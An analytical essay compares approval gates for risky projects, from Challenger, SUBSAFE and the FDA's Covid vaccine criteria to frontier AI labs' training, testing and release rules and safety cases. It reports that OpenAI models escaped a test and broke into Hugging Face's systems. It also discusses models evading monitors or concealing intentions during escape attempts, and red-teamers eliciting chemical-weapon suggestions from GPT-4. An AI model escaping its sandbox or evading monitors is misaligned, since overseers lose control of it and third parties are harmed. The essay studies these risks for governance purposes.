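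The O-ring records largely fit this description. Marshall did not report the erosion as an anomaly because it had come to regard erosion as normal. After the cold launch of January 1985, Mulloy presented an 18-page analysis that identified low temperature as a concern. By the time the analysis reached NASA's top review, it had shrunk to one chart that did not mention temperature. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan calls this loss of information between layers of management "structural secrecy".

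NASA had postponed the same launch for crosswinds only hours before the teleconference. Her theory also explains this delay, while schedule pressure alone does not. Managers were willing to wait for a recognised reason, but they did not recognise cold O-rings as one.

The theory is less convincing for the last months before the accident. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a failed joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October, another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" because he thought the company was obstructing the O-ring task force. These men no longer considered the damage normal. Marshall had also broken a rule by not reporting its launch constraint. Pressure probably explains why the managers resisted the engineers' warnings, and years of accepted damage explain why they thought this was reasonable. Vaughan does not deny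 the role of pressure, and she has warned that it persisted at NASA after the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

If she is right about the years before the accident, punishing dishonest managers would not have prevented it, because most of those involved believed they were following the rules. A rule requiring someone outside the booster project to approve any increase in the limit for acceptable damage would have been more useful.

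### Proof for every pipe joint

On 10 April 1963, the American submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The reactor then shut down, and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. The investigators also criticised the records of how the Navy's shipyard had built and maintained the boat.

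The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. The programme covers the parts that keep seawater out and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding. For each, the Navy demands "objective quality evidence", meaning a record of a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can check. For a pipe joint, the record could include the composition of the metal and the result of an inspection. An engineer's assurance that the joint is sound does not count, however experienced she is. If the record is missing, the shipyard has to test the part again or replace it, even if nothing is wrong with it. When workers open a certified system for repairs, they must document the work and restore the evidence.

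At Thiokol, the lack of data on cold launches became an argument for going ahead, whereas SUBSAFE treats missing data as a defect.

The Navy also gives responsibility for the deadline and responsibility for the standard to different people. A programme manager handles cost and schedule. Engineers with technical authority set the requirements and decide whether to allow departures from them, and a third group checks compliance. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told a congressional committee that his own post carried the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. A manager who is behind schedule can ask the engineers for a quicker solution but, unlike Mulloy, cannot waive a requirement.

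Auditors examine the evidence for each submarine before its sea trials. Other audits check whether shipyard workers follow the written procedures, which makes it harder for a yard to satisfy the Navy with good paperwork for a single boat.

A NASA team studied SUBSAFE closely in the second half of 2002 and issued an interim report on 20 December, according to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). Six weeks later, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch, and NASA had come to accept such foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion.

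### What the submarine record cannot prove

Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. J. Clarke Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee, writes that no submarine certified under the programme was lost in its first 50 years. The Scorpion was not certified; the Navy had postponed part of her safety work and restricted her diving depth in the meantime. Experts still disagree about why she sank.

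We cannot tell from these numbers how many losses SUBSAFE prevented. The Navy had lost only two submarines between the end of the Second World War and the Thresher disaster, one after a fire and one after a collision, so the rate had already fallen. Designs, training and navigation also improved after 1963, and the Navy had no similar fleet without the programme for comparison. The record also leaves out some losses. The Navy scrapped the submarine Miami after a shipyard worker set fire to her during an overhaul in 2012, but SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent arson.

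A safe return also does not prove that the evidence was sound. For decades, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. The Navy's audits did not expose her. A colleague noticed suspicious results in 2017, and Thomas later pleaded guilty to fraud. The castings did not cause any submarine to sink, perhaps because the hulls had strength to spare, but the Navy had certified boats using false records.

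### Two months of follow-up

In 2020, companies tested Covid vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers and compared their infections with those of people given a placebo. A trial could show within a few months that a vaccine worked, but not how long the protection lasted or whether side effects would appear later. For an emergency authorisation, American law required only that a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweighed its known and potential risks.

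The FDA had already damaged its reputation with this low standard. In March, it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug President Trump had promoted, for some Covid patients, then withdrew the authorisation in June. In August, the day before the Republican convention, it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients, and its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, had to apologise for exaggerating the benefit.

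For vaccines, the agency's scientists set a higher standard before they saw any results. In June, they announced that a vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective. In September, they proposed that at least half of a trial's participants should be followed for at least two months after their last dose before an emergency authorisation. Most serious side effects of earlier vaccines had appeared within six weeks, and trials with a shorter follow-up might have measured only an early peak in protection.

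Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, among the leaders in the race, had started their main trial in late July. The trial gave two doses three weeks apart, so it could not meet the requirement until after the presidential election on 3 November. Trump wanted a vaccine before then. On 23 September, he said the White House "may or may not" approve the new standard, which he said sounded like a political move. His officials held up the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October, the FDA published the criteria anyway, in briefing papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. The White House cleared the formal guidance the same day, though Trump called it a "political hit job".

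The guidance was not legally binding, and the health secretary, a member of Trump's cabinet, could have overruled the agency. Publishing the guidance made this much harder to do quietly, because doctors, journalists and the FDA's advisers could compare any application with the criteria and would easily have seen that an early authorisation was an exception.

The companies had already given the agency some support. On 8 September, the heads of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi pledged to seek authorisation only after showing that their vaccine was safe and effective in a large trial designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. The pledge carried no penalties and did not mention two months, but it let each company wait without expecting the other eight to ask for an exception. The firms also had a commercial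 reason to be careful, since a vaccine that people saw as a campaign stunt would have been hard to sell.

On 9 November, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective. They applied for authorisation on 20 November, once they had the required follow-up data. The FDA's advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December, with one abstention, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day. Newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, that day to authorise it by evening or resign. Hahn disputed this account. Any such threat came after the trial, the follow-up and the advisers' vote, so it could have changed the timing by only a day or so. Moderna applied on 30 November and received authorisation on 18 December.

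### The cost of waiting

Critics such as the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that the FDA was too slow. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States, and by mid-December more than 2,000 Americans were dying of Covid every day. A regulator who approves a harmful vaccine can expect hearings and bad press, but few people blame her for deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented.

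The two-month rule caused only part of the delay. Pfizer applied eleven days after announcing its first results, and the FDA then took three weeks to check the data and consult its advisers. The criteria may also have delayed the results. Pfizer had planned a first analysis after 32 cases but dropped it after discussions with the FDA, and had 94 cases by the time it analysed the data. An analysis in October might have shown that the vaccine worked, although the company would then have had even less safety data.

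Multiplying the daily deaths by the days of delay would overstate how many deaths the delay caused. The first American shipment contained only about three million doses, and people needed a couple of weeks to develop much protection. The factories also kept producing while the FDA deliberated, so part of the lost time could be made up later. But the first doses went to health workers and nursing-home residents, and many of the residents were at high risk of dying that winter, so an earlier start would almost certainly have saved lives.

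It is harder to say what the country gained. The extra weeks revealed no side effect serious enough to stop either vaccine. Doctors discovered the risk of heart inflammation in young men only after millions of people had been vaccinated. The trials had missed it because they were too small to detect something so rare. Longer follow-up would not have helped, because the inflammation usually appeared within days of a dose.

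The better argument for waiting is that people had to trust the vaccine enough to take it. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September, then rose to 60 per cent in late November. The published criteria may have contributed to the rise, but the excellent trial results may have too.

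### Why NASA gave way and the others held

The harm from delay does not explain the difference between NASA and the FDA. The FDA held to its standard even though delaying a vaccine could lead to deaths. In their first call on 27 January, Thiokol's staff suggested postponing the Challenger launch until noon or the afternoon, and nobody would have died because of the delay even if the 53°F limit had kept the shuttle on the ground for longer.

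Independence is a more likely explanation, although some of the people who held out worked inside the organisation under pressure. SUBSAFE's engineers belong to the Navy, and the FDA was part of an administration that wanted a vaccine quickly. But neither group was responsible for meeting the deadline. Lund was an engineer with the standing to say no, and he did until Mason asked him to think like a manager.

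The FDA also had the advantage of publishing its criteria six weeks before the first application, when nobody knew which company they would hold up or whether its vaccine would work. The two-month requirement and the 53°F limit were both somewhat arbitrary, but Thiokol's engineers had to defend theirs late at night to a customer who wanted to launch in the morning. The vaccine companies had to prove their case to the FDA, so if follow-up data were missing, they had to wait longer, whatever the reason.

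It is uncertain how much it mattered that rivals had to follow the same rule. SUBSAFE worked without a comparable race, so a common rule is not always necessary. It is also not sufficient, because the California team that cloned the insulin gene broke guidelines that its rivals also had to follow. The vaccine makers could not have bypassed the FDA in this way, because they needed its authorisation to distribute their vaccines in the United States. The common rule meant that each company lost less ground to its rivals by waiting, but the FDA also had the power to refuse what all of them wanted.

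## The approval rules AI labs have written for training, testing and internal use

Unlike the vaccine makers, who needed the FDA's consent, an American AI company mostly needs only its own approval to train a model, test it or give it to its own staff. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks.

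OpenAI has spread its rules over several documents. Some contain requirements, while others describe what the company would like to do eventually.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The main document is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. It covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical one might find and exploit unknown flaws in many heavily protected systems without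 human help. In self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

Suppose a model in development reaches High in all three. OpenAI must then protect it against theft while work continues. Because of the biology result, nobody outside the company may use the model until safeguards against misuse are in place. Because of the cybersecurity result, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing something its developers do not want) before its own staff use the model on a large scale. A trial with a few dozen employees might not count as large-scale.

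The self-improvement result requires only the security controls, although a model that speeds up AI research would do much of its work inside the company. The framework mentions a report on misalignment safeguards for models that can also work for long periods without direction, but only as a "potential response" in an area still under study.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's rules require it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI also writes. Read literally, this lets work resume once the company has specified the safeguards, though another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

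OpenAI had to apply this rule in the summer of 2026, when it had early evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. In August, according to Help Net Security, some Astra training and evaluations met new security standards, but a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and set out the safeguards required at that level. Unlike the FDA, which published its vaccine criteria before any company had applied, OpenAI had left its Critical standard open in 2025 and explained its requirements when a particular model was already waiting.

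OpenAI had not published a replacement for its 2025 Preparedness Framework by early November 2026. In May, it said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it announced a rewrite because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. But OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

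### Who can say no inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different departments. OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, so a chief executive who wants to release a model can overrule the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, however, and the board might ask the chief executive to explain them.

OpenAI's board can also hold back a model that the company's leadership has judged safe, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported. The 2025 version of the rules keeps this power. OpenAI first announced the power a month after the board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats, so their successors have reason to hesitate before overruling him on a valuable product.

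OpenAI has moved its safety staff closer to the people who train the models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes a July reorganisation under which the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, as does Saachi Jain, the new interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that safety had become harder to coordinate. He argued that safety staff needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

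Chen has a point, since an adviser who first hears about a training run after the team has planned it can do little except delay it. But the US Navy's submarine programme puts one manager in charge of the schedule and engineers he doesn't control in charge of the safety requirements. At OpenAI, one vice-president now answers for both research and safety. If a training run is late and its safety evidence is weak, she has to settle a conflict between her own responsibilities.

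### Rules written after the summer of 2026

Until 2026, developers treated evaluations mainly as a source of evidence for other decisions. That changed at OpenAI after its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The company stopped work in its research clusters that involved frontier models running code or using tools with access to the internet. It then restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume, Help Net Security reports. Glaese told reporters that however long it takes to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

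This worked as a gate because runs waited by default until approved. It covered evaluation runs as well as training, and approval depended on whether the computers were secure enough, which an approver can judge before knowing what the model will do. OpenAI's new monitoring rule is broader, since it applies to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But like any monitoring, it cannot prevent a dangerous run from starting.

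In September, OpenAI proposed going further for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier RL run. According to IT之家, three people could each veto the run: the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. If "head of safety" means Jain's post, one of the three might report to another.

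The guidelines also call for dissents and "pre-mortems", exercises in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. If there had been a written dissent, the officials who never heard Roger Boisjoly's objections to the Challenger launch could have read them beforehand. Another useful proposal, mentioned in The Indian Express, is for developers to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set "blocking thresholds" for the result.

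Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but thought three vetoes at a similar level of management were too few. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. More vetoes would make it harder for a sponsor to win over everyone who holds one, but would also give a colleague with a grudge or a competing project the power to stop a run.

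For Astra, the company added a gate for internal deployment. Lehane described it as a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" before broader use inside the company. Most of the older thresholds depended on a model's abilities, but Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its developers want. The word "broader" again implies that some staff could use the model before it had passed.

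On 18 November, OpenAI described a more general arrangement in which a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know how well the model behaves, and it believes that frontier training should run without live internet access. Once employees use the model for practical work, they can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems, according to IT之家. Safety then depends much more on the model's own behaviour and much less on isolation.

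The November post requires a review but is vague about who conducts it. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so a research team's own review could satisfy the text. If the wording were "must", an employee could tell whether a promotion to the next stage was valid.

### What OpenAI requires and what it hopes to do

OpenAI has committed to put safeguards in place before releasing a model rated High, to halt at Critical, and to hold a safety review between stages. It also made the alignment evaluation mandatory for Astra. It has been more cautious about safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star" in September. It said then that it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had begun to put the recommendations into effect.

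By November, OpenAI said it had "introduced" safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This suggests that staff were writing some form of safety case for real models, but it does not establish that every frontier run needed one before it could start, or that all three senior people had a working veto. The proposal for common industry standards, which InfoCom reported in December, is further from being a rule. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first capability limit under that scheme to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

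OpenAI has a separate policy with a firmer basis, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet laws in California and the European Union. The policy covers risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from one incident, a threshold far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It requires OpenAI to justify in writing why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, and to include foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. But it applies mainly to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

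The same document says OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because tests could not rule it out. That practice would have helped Thiokol's engineers in 1986, when the lack of flight data below 53°F counted in favour of launching.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

AI developers' safety policies have included gates on development almost from the start. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made an early comparison of three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved inadequate. By 2025, the main developers differed mostly in who made the decision and how much they said about it.

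Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3 and ASL-4, for models that crossed its thresholds. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a LessWrong comparison, explains that staff had to write a Capability Report and have it approved by the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board. Anthropic could delay release or limit further training. For some advanced models, it also required an "affirmative case" that identified the risks of misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. This is similar to a safety case and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026.

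Google DeepMind used "alert thresholds", test results chosen to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reached one, a corporate body such as the AGI Safety Council had to review and approve a response plan, according to *All the labs AI safety plans*. General release required an approved safety case. In September 2025, the company extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that might greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no equivalent requirement at its High level for self-improvement.

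Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 barred the release of any model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. It also required Meta to stop development if the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. Senior managers could approve a release, ask for more tests or demand further safeguards. The rule on development depended on the model's planned use, so Meta might have to stop developing a model intended for open download but could continue if it planned to offer the same model as a restricted service.

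xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 was unusual in stating numerical pass marks. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases of a test called MASK, which puts models under pressure to contradict what they appear to believe. An auditor could easily check both numbers, but a model that lied in 49 per cent of the cases would have passed. These criteria governed deployment, not the start of a training run.

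| Rule | What needs approval | Approver | Evidence | Who can overrule | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Release at High; large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity; development at Critical | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Capability tests and reports on safeguards | Board | Reports on capabilities and safeguards at launch |
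| OpenAI, training guidelines (September 2026, not yet codified) | Continuing a frontier RL run | Research lead or vice-president, head of safety, chief scientist | Safety case, with dissents | Any one of the three can veto | The guidelines |
| OpenAI, staged reviews (November 2026) | Moving from research to internal use, and from there to release | Not clearly named; advisory group "may" review | Tests of the model and its safeguards | Board committee oversees | A general description |
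| Anthropic (May 2025, since replaced) | Models that cross a threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board | Capability Report; affirmative case for some models | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust brought in for high-risk cases | Summaries of reports |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Release after an alert threshold; some large-scale internal use | Corporate safety councils | Response plan and safety case | None named | Test results in model documentation |
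| Meta (February 2025) | Release; further development at the highest risk level | Senior managers | Risk assessment for the planned use | None named | Model cards and papers |
| xAI (August 2025) | Deployment | Staff responsible for each risk | Scores on set tests | None named | Test results in model cards |

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's plan to publish reports with each launch. These reports help outsiders judge a release, but they arrive too late for anyone outside to question the training run or the months of internal use before the launch. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most of the testing also takes place inside the companies that want to use the results.

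### How a safety case argues

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This is stricter than the usual alternative to a safety case, which is a set of test results and a conclusion that nothing looked alarming. The paper was written mainly with deployment in mind, but the method works for a training run too.

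Suppose a laboratory wants to start an RL run in which a model practises writing and running code. A good main claim would be that the model will not reach any computer outside the training cluster during the run. This is better than claiming that the model is safe, which no evidence could settle. Three further claims could support the main claim, namely that the cluster has no usable route to the internet, that the model rarely looks for one, and that monitors will catch an attempt in time.

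Each claim needs its own evidence. For the first, engineers can have their strongest existing model try to break out, as OpenAI says it does continuously. For the second, they can count how often earlier versions ignored limits in tests. For the third, they can stage escapes, record how many the monitors notice, and measure how long it takes to stop the run. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's Control Room system can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command. Stopping a run quickly therefore also depends on how soon somebody gives the command.

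The approver then has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. If 300 independent attempts to break out have all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 100 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. If the model also tries to escape in one task out of 1,000, and the monitors miss one attempt in ten, the three rates multiply to one undetected escape per million tasks. For a run of two million tasks, the laboratory should be prepared for about two undetected escapes.

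These numbers are invented, but they give an approver a specific estimate to dispute rather than a vague reassurance. She might ask for 3,000 attempts instead of 300, which could lower the estimate to one undetected escape in five such runs. She should also ask whether the safeguards might fail together. A model that has learned to conceal its intentions could look harmless in the tests and also evade the monitors. If the monitors missed every attempt, the estimate of two escapes would rise to 20.

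The case also has to include the conditions that would make it invalid. A model changes as it trains, so evidence from last week's version may no longer apply. It therefore makes sense that OpenAI's September guidelines refer to continuing a run as well as starting one. The lab could promise to pause the run and update the case whenever the model's hacking scores rise by a set amount.

A real attempt at such an argument began in November 2026, when OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its models and internal material. One of them, Apollo Research, is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors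 could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on a record of how a model behaves with employees, which does not exist until they have used it, so a case written for one stage cannot simply be reused at another.

### Whether AI safety cases are rigorous enough

Safety cases come from industries that have had decades to learn how their machines fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with this older practice and argues for rethinking their foundations. OpenAI has admitted that the older industries' rigour is hard to match, and attributes the difficulty to the complexity that each new level of AI capability brings.

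An engineer certifying a valve can check records of how often similar valves have leaked, but an AI developer has no comparable record for a model that does not exist yet. In the example above, the least certain figure is the rate at which the model tries to escape, because it is based on earlier versions and on situations the testers thought of.

Mowshowitz worries about the habit of working through a list of known dangers, and doubts that even full compliance with OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. This would improve the evidence, because a lab that records only successful violations can't tell how often its models attempt them.

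Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the people who must accept the safety case before a run can proceed work for OpenAI. Older industries have had outsiders judge safety cases. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator, which had to accept them before an installation could operate.

Even an established industry can write a bad safety case. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared and checked it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"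 because it had been flying for more than 30 years.

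## AI release approvals under deadline, 2022 to early 2026

Before 2026, disputes about AI companies' approval rules mostly concerned public releases or live tests on people who did not know they were using an unreleased model. Critics have accused companies of skipping a review, changing its conclusion or leaving too little time for it. These failures need different remedies. In 2023, for instance, Google's reviewers reached a conclusion that their manager reportedly deleted, so more time would not have helped them.

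### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, well before any law required one. Models that reached capability thresholds defined by the two companies needed the board's review before their first release or their use in another product. Microsoft described this process to the British government and named GPT-4 among the models that had gone through it.

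But in late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about the test in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that a small number of users had seen results from an early version of GPT-4, and said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. The approval was retroactive, like President Reagan's finding on the missile flight.

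The accounts differ on who was to blame. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Kokotajlo complained that the safety board, once it knew, did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the model more widely. Both may be true, since Microsoft had the model and the users and could start a test even if OpenAI objected.

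Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, also blames the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one. The book also reports that the directors learned of the India test when an employee told one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

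Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that according to the legal department a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review. The company's top lawyer told her that he had not said this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who voted to dismiss Altman, confirmed in October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said that much of his material came from Murati and that he had not checked it with others. The evidence that Altman misled people is therefore weaker than the evidence that the India test lacked approval, which Microsoft has admitted.

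OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, answered Toner by citing an outside law firm's review, which had found that worries about product safety did not lead to Altman's dismissal. That finding concerns the directors' motives and doesn't settle whether the approvals existed. Toner could check Altman's claim about the three additions because the safety board kept records. She had no reason to ask for a record of the India test because nobody had told her about it.

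Both companies have since written new rules. In September 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release, and Altman left that committee. But under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership may decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". A chief executive could therefore skip the advisers today without breaking the company's rules, although the directors could reverse the decision. Microsoft published a framework in February 2025 that gives its executives the final decision.

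### The risk assessment for Bard

Google's reviewers were supposed to uphold its AI Principles. Under the first principle, reprinted in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company would proceed with a project only if it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. This standard is vague. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and became more willing to take risks. Employees quoted in a press report, preserved in the AI Incident Database, said the leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in products that Google called "experiments".

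That month, Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation group, told her reviewers that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Products still had to score 100 per cent on child safety, but 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on fairness. Lowering a pass mark in advance at least lets everyone see the new standard, so this was less serious than what Gennai was later accused of.

In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended in a risk evaluation that Google block the release of Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, because they thought the chatbot produced dangerous or false statements. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks, according to Business Insider India. Bloomberg instead reported that she overruled the evaluation, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot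 Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. Removing an objection, unlike overruling it and leaving it on file, may lead the next reader to think nobody objected.

Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders from several departments, who made the decision. She also told the New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. Her reply does not contradict the main accusation, since she could have added risks and still deleted the recommendation. It is unclear whether the leaders who approved Bard knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop it. Google has not published the document, and the accusers are anonymous.

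The word "experiment" lowered the public's expectations and, if Gennai's account of the rules is right, also took away the reviewers' right to object to a launch. The CIA had similarly used the word "research" to exempt its tests on strangers from the approval that its operations needed.

Google also denies that it hurried. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* reports that Elizabeth Reid, the vice-president in charge of Search, testified to this at the government's antitrust trial, but the site's writer did not believe her. Google had announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a new Bing with OpenAI's technology. But Google first opened Bard only to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain, with disclaimers, and said it had limited the launch because of the internal debate. If so, the reviewers had some effect, though they achieved much less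 than they had asked for.

In early 2024, Google broke up the Responsible Innovation group and moved most of the reviewers to its trust and safety department. That May, Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework. The framework deals with severe dangers such as large cyberattacks, so it would not have covered the false and harmful answers that worried Bard's reviewers.

### From six months to a few days

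OpenAI spent much longer testing GPT-4 before its public release in March 2023 than later models. The Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* (2023) describes how 50 academics and other experts spent six months trying to get harmful or unwanted output from the model. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, used it to suggest a new nerve agent. He also connected it to scientific papers and other outside sources and used it to propose a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon.

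In December 2023, OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which required tests for catastrophic risks and barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" with its safeguards in place. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was an early trial of these rules. In July, employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Invitations to the launch party had gone out before testing began.

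A representative of OpenAI gave a different account in the same report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. He said the team responsible for the tests had the full support of top executives. When he saw in April that time would be short, he agreed with them on a fallback plan to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already examined, if the tests found anything alarming. A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

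The fallback was sensible because an approver can refuse more easily if refusal does not cancel the event. Thiokol's engineers had no such fallback to offer NASA. But the plan works only if the tests can find a problem in the time allowed. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" and therefore acceptable, and I know of no later discovery that contradicts that rating.

Most of the outside testers who spoke to Sherwood News in 2024 thought OpenAI took safety seriously and found the process robust. They could judge the testing they took part in, but not how the company used their findings or whether it would have delayed a launch.

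Citing eight people familiar with the process, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers now sometimes had only days to assess OpenAI's models. Some had less than a week before the planned release of the o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and was balancing speed and thoroughness well.

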